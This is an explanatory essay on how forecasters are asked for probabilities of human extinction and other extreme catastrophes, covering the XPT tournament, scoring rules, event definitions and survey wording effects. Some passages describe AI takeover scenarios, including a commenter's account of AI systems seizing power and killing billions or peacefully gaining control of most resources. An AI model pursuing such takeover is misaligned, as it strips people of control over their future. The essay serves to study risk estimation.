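# Asking forecasters for the probability of extinction and other extreme catastrophes

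## Why these questions differ from ordinary forecasting questions

Estimates of existential risk are probabilities that people assign to human extinction or to another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Nobody can calculate such a probability the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, so researchers ask people for it. This is called elicitation, and it follows a set procedure with fixed question wording, a response scale, and sometimes supporting material and a reward.

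The published answers disagree widely. The most systematic attempt so far to collect them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions) put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. Both groups answered the same questions and spent months arguing with each other before giving their final numbers.

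Most of the difficulty in forecasting extinction and other extreme catastrophes comes from not being able to wait and see who was right, as one can with the weather.

### How the institute ran the tournament

Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Some accounts swap the two figures, including the opening of a companion post by Hadshar on AI risk. But Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is only consistent with Williams's count.

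The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc. They had shown their skill on questions like who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, most of which had to resolve within two years of the forecast. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biology or existential risk in general, and the institute does not claim that they represent their fields.

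Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and let everyone revise again. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts before its members made their final forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning during the process.

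There were 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the core ones about extinction and mass death, giving separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 nearer-term questions on matters such as spending on the largest AI training runs. The institute feared that written arguments about extinction from pathogens would help somebody cause it, so it kept the topic out of the team discussions and asked about it in separate surveys before and after. It offered prizes for persuasive written arguments and for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates, it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports that participants typically put in dozens of hours.

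The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at its start. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so humanity could count as extinct even if a few villages survived. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog review of the results, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history meets even the 10% threshold, since the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity but did so over decades.

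The gap between the groups varied a great deal with the cause. These are the medians for extinction by 2100, as Hadshar, Williams and Karger give them:

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

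The expert figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens come from specialists in each field, and only seven specialists answered on pathogens. The institute asked about the total risk in a separate question, and the superforecasters' figures for the four listed causes add up to less than half of their 1% total. The list leaves out some causes, and medians of separate questions do not have to sum, but a gap this large suggests that people's estimates of such small probabilities are not very firm.

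Experts and superforecasters agree almost exactly on risks such as asteroid impacts, where they can count past events. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every risk. It is decent evidence, though both groups may have relied on the same published impact rates. A long record does not guarantee agreement, however. In Clancy's table of pandemic forecasts, experts gave an 8.14% chance, and superforecasters a 3.62% chance, that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, although both groups had centuries of epidemics to consult.

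### Scoring a forecast of rain

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. This is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly she believes it will rain given what she knows. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is therefore worth 70 cents to her. A colleague with a better radar picture can give 90% without either of them having made a mistake.

To check a forecast of rain, someone has to specify beforehand what counts as rain, such as at least 0.2 millimetres in the gauge at the city airport between one midnight and the next. Afterwards, someone reads the gauge and rules yes or no, and that ruling is the question's resolution. Resolution can involve judgement. For the XPT's question about pathogens escaping from laboratories, the institute planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that a given outbreak had started in a lab, and to count an answer of 30% as 0.3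 of an event.

One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. But if a forecaster says 70% on a hundred days and it rains on only forty of them, her forecasts are too high. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and a forecaster can only show it over many questions.

Calibration also isn't enough. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a man who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone wondering about an umbrella. A useful score has to favour people who can tell the wet days from the dry ones as well. The Brier score does this with the formula

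(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The man who always says 30% averages 0.21. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about the frequencies, averages 0.09. Both are calibrated and the second is much more useful.

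The Brier score has another property, which makes it fit for handing out prizes. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The penalty she expects from announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and since she can't do anything about the second term, her best move is to set p equal to q. If she believes 70% and announces 90% to sound confident, her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. A formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting what she believes is a proper scoring rule.

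The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast of rain gets a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters little for everyday probabilities but a lot for tiny ones. If one forecaster gives an event one chance in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and the event happens, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. A forecaster who said exactly zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty.

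### What breaks when the event is extinction

Humanity has never gone extinct, so no forecaster has a calibration record on the question. Karger adds that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. At lower probabilities, the format of the answer can affect an estimate more than the respondent's beliefs do. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower.

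If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to resolve the question or collect a prize, as Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out about the tournament's incentives. Forecasters can be rewarded only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero gets the best Brier score. The Brier score is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule for a forecaster who cares only about the reward.

The 2100 questions resolve 78 years after the participants answered them, so few participants can expect to see the result. Humanity's survival would also barely distinguish a forecaster who said 6% from one who said 1%. Their Brier penalties would be 0.0036 and 0.0001, and an observer who had trusted them equally should, by Bayes' rule, then favour the second by about 51 to 49.

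Some definitions also rest on a value judgement. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Two people could agree on everything that happened in a century and still disagree about whether that potential had been destroyed. Value loss, the shortfall between how good the future turns out and how good it could have been, has the same problem and may involve no deaths.

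Questions about mass death avoid some of these problems. If 10% of humanity dies, the survivors can count the dead and pay whoever forecast correctly. This may help explain why the two groups in the XPT differ by a factor of about two on mass death but by a factor of six on extinction. This is weak evidence, though, because in percentage points the gap is larger for mass death (11 points against 5).

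The obvious response is to ask about nearer-term events. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal that came out a few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance: questions with quick, clear resolutions have a debatable connection to extinction, while those that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. They expect the exercise to be useful even if forecasters can see only one to five years ahead, because people who revise their views quickly could guide small, timely policy changes. They concede that this depends on the events people watch really being precursors of the catastrophe. That is hard to establish for a catastrophe without precedent.

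Missing feedback may also affect how people argue. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the XPT results, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if people look for confirmation when they are less at risk of an embarrassing score. They note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This seems to be weak evidence, since an honest forecaster who expects the danger to arrive late would do the same. They also found that these proponents overestimated how worried everybody else was about the long range, which is harder to explain away. Near-term results haven't shown which side is right either, since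 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds no correlation so far between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Before the XPT, most published figures came from individual scholars or small surveys. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. Karger remarks that many people cite the book's table of estimates, although they are one person's estimates and Ord is not a specialist in most of the fields they cover. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus run similar questions.

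Karger argues for asking these questions because people in policy debates already rely on such probabilities without stating them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI, or in workshops on AI and biological weapons, assume that the risks are large enough to matter but rarely give a starting figure. He compares the project with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of economic growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison holds for tracking opinion but not for checking its accuracy, because economic forecasters soon find out how they did. Karger also grants that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind help people make decisions, and that policymakers will struggle to act on a crowd's number without an explanation of the mechanism behind it.

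The clearest example of a decision that depends on the answers comes from Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who asked whether a funder should try to speed up science. His preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science also means that more people will be able to engineer deadly viruses sooner. As long as those viruses cannot end civilisation, Clancy finds that the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise annual mortality by roughly 0.15 percentage points. The XPT forecasts from both groups imply a much smaller increase.

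Once Clancy includes extinction in his model, the result depends on which forecasters the funder believes. He derives annual extinction risks from the forecasts of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, and the experts' figure is 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, one version of his model implies that science should not be accelerated if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and he regards the XPT forecasts as the best that anyone can feasibly produce. That view is defensible, but whether a whole grant programme is estimated to do good or harm still depends on a choice between two groups whose extinction forecasts nobody can yet score.

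Other decisions are less sensitive to who is right about extinction. Hadshar reports that the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, so a funder with a small sum could act on that without settling the disagreement. The superforecasters favored AI even though their median probability of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as high for nuclear war as for AI (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the margin. When the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, they put nuclear war first.

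## Deciding which event to ask about: extinction, mass death or loss of value

In the XPT, the superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A funder who asks them which danger is bigger will therefore get a different answer for each event. Anyone running an elicitation has to choose the event first, based partly on what they care about and partly on what forecasters can sensibly answer.

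### What the candidate events include

Extinction is the narrowest event to ask about. Mass death is broader in one respect, because it requires only that a stated share of humanity die within a stated period, and the survivors may rebuild everything. But a slow extinction, in which birth rates stay too low for several centuries, would never count as mass death. Unrecoverable collapse falls between the two, with some people surviving but their descendants never rebuilding an advanced civilisation.

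The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "existential risk", defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2013 he divided these outcomes into four classes: humanity goes extinct early, survives without ever reaching technological maturity, reaches maturity in a dismal form that can't be repaired, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. A stable worldwide dictatorship could meet the definition even if nobody died when it took power.

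Ord also defines existential catastrophe by humanity's potential, and he sorts the outcomes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

These definitions work poorly for outcomes that are almost permanent. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of a totalitarian regime that leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so by Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe took place, even though people had every reason to fear the regime as one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing and humanity has a 5% chance of regaining its old prospects. The regime's takeover then destroys 95% of the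 expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. This seems to me the better definition for deciding what to prevent, but it makes a forecasting question harder to resolve, because the judge needs another probability estimate to decide whether the event happened.

Loss of value is an even broader category because it does not require an event. The future could fall far short of what was possible because nobody tried something better.

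An invented example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the following mutually exclusive futures, and gives the remaining 64% to futures that lose almost no value.

| Invented future | Probability | Extinction | Mass death | Loses over 50% of value | Loses over 30% of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Collapse that kills half of humanity, then recovery | 3% | no | yes | no | no |
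| Permanent tyranny without mass death | 2% | no | no | yes | yes |
| Prosperous future that loses 40% of attainable value | 30% | no | no | no | yes |
| **Total for the event** | | **1%** | **4%** | **3%** | **33%** |

A person with the same beliefs throughout can answer 1% for extinction, 4% for mass death, 3% for a loss of over 50% of the value, and 33% for a loss of over 30%. Mass death and a loss of over 50% have similar probabilities in this example, but extinction is the only outcome that counts as both. Lowering the value-loss threshold from 50% to 30% raises the answer elevenfold, although no future has become more likely.

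The example also assumes that the forecaster can say what share of the attainable value each future loses, which depends on what the forecaster cares about. If the best attainable future includes billions of settled planets, a comfortable civilisation that stays on Earth loses nearly all of that value. A forecaster who cares mainly about the lives of people now alive would still call that future a success.

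### A survey that asked about value

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, put two questions about loss of value to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question set a date by which the loss had to occur.

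The recipients included staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Bensinger's institute, and researchers at university groups in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four of them replied, or about 38%. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for too little safety research and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems that do not do what their deployers intend. Among the respondents who added comments, answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

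These people had chosen to work on the problem, and Bensinger warned that those with certain views may have been more willing to reply. Staff at his own institute don't seem to have dominated the result, though. They made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

In a note, Bensinger explained what respondents should compare the future with when they read "than it could have been". For the question about safety research, he asked them to imagine a world as similar to ours as possible, except that civilisation puts a huge effort into technical AI safety. He suggested picturing ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers, emulated on computers, who get 200 subjective years to work on the problem well before anyone builds human-level AI. He told respondents not to compare the future with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

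The note was necessary because the answer can depend on which future the respondent uses for comparison. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, the future after the huge research effort 60, and the actual future 50. The actual future then loses half of what was possible in principle but only a sixth of what the research effort would have secured. A respondent who compares it with the best possible future could reasonably call its value "drastically less", while one who follows Bensinger's note probably would not.

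Even with the note, respondents imagined different worlds. One thought that a civilisation's willingness to hold back for so long would remove most of the danger, whatever the researchers found. Another doubted that such a world could put so much work into technical safety without also doing far more about governance and ethics. A third had assumed that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built the AI, and said their answer would rise from 15% to about 30% if the researchers built it themselves.

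Bensinger's note left the comparison unclear for the question about AI systems and their deployers, and one respondent asked which worlds the question was about. Another gave 50%, which included futures in which humanity never develops advanced AI, but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. A respondent who gave 56% would have said 38% on a literal reading, because the people who deploy AI might want something bad for the world.

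These swings come from a few respondents who wrote comments, so they do not show how much the typical answer would change. But the respondents were specialists who had been given a clarifying note, and some still changed their answers by a factor of two or three depending on how they read the question. The general public would probably not interpret it more consistently.

The word "drastically" was also ambiguous, because Bensinger did not say what fraction of the future's value had to be lost. One respondent could not tell whether it covered only disasters or also a future much better than the present that could have been better still, and gave 20% as a compromise. In the invented example, the narrower reading gives 3% and the broader one gives 33%.

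A reader who kept a database of existential risk estimates found that the survey's results were about the fourth highest of roughly fifteen. Several of the other estimates stopped at a date such as 2070 or covered only one kind of AI disaster, so part of the difference may come from the survey's broader question rather than from more pessimistic respondents.

### Whether a broader event brings people closer together

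*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that asked the same people about several events, some defined more broadly than others. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 to find out why the XPT's participants had disagreed so much about AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

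Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. The institute found them mostly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read background material on the case for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would shift their long-term forecasts.

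The institute defined the main event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI, as human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years without a break, world output stayed under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stayed under one million. During the project, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public took AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate explains little of the small convergence.

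The institute then tried wider events. It asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100. At a participant's suggestion, it also ran a survey on a cluster of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the medians, with the gaps worked out from them:

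| Event caused by AI | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any outcome in the severe cluster by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any outcome in the severe cluster within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The ratio between the groups' forecasts shrinks at every step, but the gap in percentage points grows when the event changes from existential catastrophe to 60% of humanity dying. That gap is still larger than at the start when the event is the whole severe cluster before 2100. The groups are closer by both measures only at the thousand-year horizon.

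The longer horizon brings the two groups' forecasts closer because the skeptics expect the danger to come later. They give the severe cluster 12% between 2100 and 2200 and another 20% between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group adds only 3% and 1% for those periods. Agreement about the total risk by 3023 is of little use to somebody deciding what to do this decade if one group expects most of the danger before 2100 and the other expects it afterwards.

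I would treat the agreement with care for other reasons too. The institute picked the participants because they disagreed about extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100, so one would expect a smaller gap on nearly any other question. The thousand-year figures are also rough. The skeptics' 30% is 100% minus their median of 70% for none of the severe outcomes happening, but their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%. Medians of separate questions do not have to add up, but this mismatch makes me doubt that the exact closeness of 30% and 40% means much.

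The more detailed answers show where the groups disagree. The concerned group put the chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the skeptics put it at about 0.02%. But when the institute asked about a future in which people survive in misery, mainly because humans use AI to do great harm, the skeptics gave the higher probability, 4% against 2%. Asking only about extinction would have made the skeptics seem to think AI is safe, although several of them said they considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

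### What the numerical definition left out

The institute had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. After interviews with experts, it could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers also thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

A reader named Ryan disagreed strongly in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study. He estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI, and he saw no reason why an AI takeover should shrink the economy or leave fewer than a million people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but then run a rapidly growing economy and leave the survivors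 a tiny fraction of its resources. In another, they obtain legal rights, compete in the market and end up owning most of what there is, without ever using violence. He counts both as existential catastrophes because humanity has lost control of its future, though he grants that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful version is.

The same gap affected one forecast in the study. The most worried participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55%, explaining that discussion had made scenarios in which AI takes over without promptly causing extinction seem more likely. The participant put the probability of such a takeover at about 10%, so the lower estimate did not reflect growing optimism about AI.

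Forecasters also may not fully take in a definition, even when its criteria are numerical. One skeptic, who had weeks to study the definition, raised a forecast partly after noticing that a disaster could count even if the last people died long after 2100. The skeptic later worked out that output below $1 trillion would probably mean the death of at least 85% of humanity, and partly for that reason lowered the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

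The institute also tried to address loss of control directly by asking in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". But the event could include a world in which people choose to follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, and some participants did not regard displacement as bad. The answers therefore show a large disagreement about AI's future power but little about how much value anyone expects to be lost. The institute accepted this criticism and asked for better wordings.

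### The size of the loss

All of these questions reduce a range of possible losses to a yes or no. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, has long objected to this. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research group identified the superforecasters, on the difference between predicting whether an event will happen and being exposed to a loss that depends on how severe it is. By 2022 the two were on opposite sides, with Taleb and colleagues calling superforecasting research a masquerade that replaced proper statistics for extreme events with sports-like tournaments.

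The argument about size is easiest to follow with a calculation. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance of killing at least a million people, so that a yes-or-no question with that threshold gets the same answer for both. Beyond the threshold, let the probability of ever larger death tolls fall as a power of their size:

P(deaths > x) = 1% × (1 million / x)^α

When α is 3, doubling the death toll divides the probability by eight. When α is 1.1, it divides the probability by only about 2.1, and statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If the threshold is K, the average death toll among the events that pass it is

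αK / (α − 1)

which gives 1.5 million for the first hazard and 11 million for the second. At an α of 1 or below the average is infinite. In reality the size of the world's population limits the toll, and with a limit of eight billion the second hazard's average comes down to about 7 million. Even then, events that kill over 100 million people account for about two fifths of the expected deaths, although fewer than one in a hundred of the events that pass the threshold are that large. A forecaster could have a perfect record on the yes-or-no question and still know almost nothing about the part of the risk that matters most.

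Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were never meant to estimate this kind of tail risk. American intelligence agencies sponsored them to get better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. They did not ask questions such as whether a war would kill a hundred million people the next day, because nearly everyone would have answered correctly.

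They also argue that better forecasts help people who fear extreme losses. Suppose a government wants an alarm that catches half of all real threats. In their illustrative curves, it would have to accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters, but only 16% with superforecasters. They leave policymakers to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because that is a value judgement. However, their figures suggest that the advantage shrinks for a very cautious government. To catch 99% of threats, it would have to accept false alarms in 96% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters and 90% with superforecasters.

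I think their strongest point is that Taleb's side cannot avoid probabilities. Taleb and colleagues grant that some claims of risk are frivolous, and rejecting such a claim means judging it too unlikely to act on. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. They also concede that estimating the tail would need different methods, in which forecasters give a whole distribution of outcomes and scoring rules penalise them heavily for missing a very unlikely event.

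For existential risk, the objection about size is stronger for some events than for others. If only deaths among people now alive count, every extinction is the same size, so a yes-or-no question loses little information. A yes-or-no question about mass death loses much more, because "at least 10%" includes both a disaster that kills 10% of people and one that kills 99%. Questions about loss of value have the same problem. In the invented example, if tyranny destroys 90% of the attainable value, the average loss across all futures is about 15%, and 12 of those percentage points come from the prosperous future, which a 50% threshold ignores.

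### Extinction, value and the case for several thresholds

One argument for asking about extinction is that people mean nearly the same thing by the word. There is no clear line between severe outcomes short of extinction and milder ones, so forecasters asked about "other severe harms" may have quite different things in mind. Forecasters can also discuss evidence about how extinction might happen without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Previous surveys have used the word too, which makes it easier to track opinion over time.

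Some evidence also suggests that disagreement about AI risk is mostly factual. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts rather than morals, and it interprets the institute's study the same way. If so, asking about loss of value would add a moral disagreement to a factual one and make the answers harder to interpret. However, podcast guests who argue about extinction or unemployment seldom have to say whether a peaceful world run by AI would be a catastrophe, so their agreement on values may not extend to that question.

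Extinction is also less clear-cut than it looks. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), pointed out that the tournament's criterion, a fall to 5,000 people, means that about 99.99994% of humanity dies. He guessed that many forecasters had in mind a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. If he is right, the XPT's extinction forecasts are too high for the event as the institute defined it. The institute could test his guess by asking about both events. Future technology may make extinction even harder to define. Ryan counts successors that humanity has deliberately chosen as human even if they are not biological, and some of the skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually in ways that did not cleanly fit the study's criteria.

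Asking about loss of value comes closer to what many people worry about. Someone who wants to protect humanity's long-term prospects has as much reason to fear a permanent tyranny as a plague that kills everyone, if both would destroy most of the future's potential value. A question about extinction would not cover the tyranny, and a question about mass death would count disasters from which humanity would fully recover. But nobody has yet written a question about value that specialists all interpret the same way, and to resolve such a question, judges would have to compare the actual future with one that never happened.

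For most purposes it seems better to ask about several events than to look for a single perfect one. Grilo suggested adding questions between the XPT's two thresholds, with 10% of humanity surviving, then 1%, and so on down. This would also go some way towards meeting Taleb's objection, because the answers trace how the probability falls as the loss grows. If L is the share of humanity that dies, the average loss is the area under that curve:

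E[L] = ∫₀¹ P(L ≥ x) dx

Two points on the curve leave a wide range for the expected share of humanity killed. Suppose that one forecaster gave the superforecasters' median answers, 9% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction, and that every extinction would be sudden. The expected share killed in these disasters could be as low as 1.8%, if every disaster short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, or almost 9%, if every one killed nearly everybody. If the forecaster also gave an invented answer of 3% for the death of at least half of humanity, the range would shrink to between 2.6% and 6%. Extra thresholds also make careless answers easier to spot, since the probability can never rise as the required death toll goes up. They cannot make forecasters better at judging very small probabilities, which is the other half of Taleb's complaint.

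A scale of deaths doesn't cover a tyranny that kills nobody, so that outcome needs its own question, preferably one that describes it without asking whether it is a catastrophe. An example is "AI systems control most of the world's resources, and no human institution can take that control back." It would still be hard to judge whether this had happened, but forecasters can agree on its probability while disagreeing about how bad it would be. A question about value should state the comparison future and ask about at least two fractions of value lost, such as 30% and 50%. If a forecaster's probabilities for losing at least those fractions are as far apart as 33% and 3%, most of the risk they report is of losing between 30% and 50% of the value.

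## Writing the question: conditions, causes, time limits and framing

People can give different answers to two questions about the same event if one names a cause, sets a deadline or tells them what to assume. Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the later surveys, it gave different respondents slightly different versions of a question about extinction, so comparing their answers shows how much small changes in wording matter.

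### Naming a cause

The 2023 edition went to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report, each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three began "What probability do you put on", and they continued like this:

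- General wording: "future AI advances causing" the outcome.
- Control wording: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome.
- 100-year wording: the same as the general wording, with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

| Wording | Respondents 2022 | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Respondents 2023 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
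| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control wording describes a narrower event than the general one but got the higher answers. Every future in which people die out because they could not control AI is also a future in which AI advances caused their extinction. AI could cause extinction in other ways too, for instance if a terrorist used an obedient system to design a pathogen. For any one person, then,

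P(catastrophe from failure to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Someone who answered 10% to the control wording and 5% to the general wording would be incoherent, in the sense that a bookmaker could be certain of profiting from them. The bookmaker would sell them a ticket paying $1 if the narrower event happened, for 10 cents, and buy from them a ticket paying $1 if the broader event happened, for 5 cents. If the narrower event happened, the broader one would have happened too, and the two payouts would cancel. Otherwise the bookmaker would owe nothing. Assuming the bets could be settled, the bookmaker would make at least 5 cents.

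Nobody answered both questions, so the survey does not show that any individual held both views. Rounding may also exaggerate the gap. If most people choose round figures such as 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Of the 661 respondents who saw the control wording, 51.4% answered 10% or higher. If ten fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

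Rounding and chance probably do not explain the whole difference, though. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points in 2023, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and they differ in the same direction in 2022. The loss-of-control wording may make the catastrophe easier to imagine by describing how it happens. Or some respondents may have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow from it. Nobody has tested either explanation on this question, but a researcher could do so by asking some respondents how likely a loss of control is before asking about its consequences.

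AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, answers to the general wording now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled in a year while the mean had risen by only about two points, which again suggests that many respondents answered 5% or 10%.

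Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% for three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 respondents. Readers cannot tell from that mean whether the control wording still draws higher answers. In 2023, the control and 100-year wordings together averaged 16.9%, close to the 16.2% for the general wording, but only because the control average was well above 16.2% and the 100-year average was below it. Anyone who publishes a pooled result should therefore also give the result for each wording.

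### Asking for a date or a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event will probably happen but does not know when. For each future year, she has some probability that it will have happened by then, and these probabilities form a curve. To answer a fixed-year question, such as "How likely is this by 2050?", she gives the probability for a stated year. To answer a fixed-probability question, such as "By what year will there be a 50% chance of this?", she gives the year when the curve reaches a stated probability. Both answers are points on the same curve, so the two kinds of question should lead to the same forecast.

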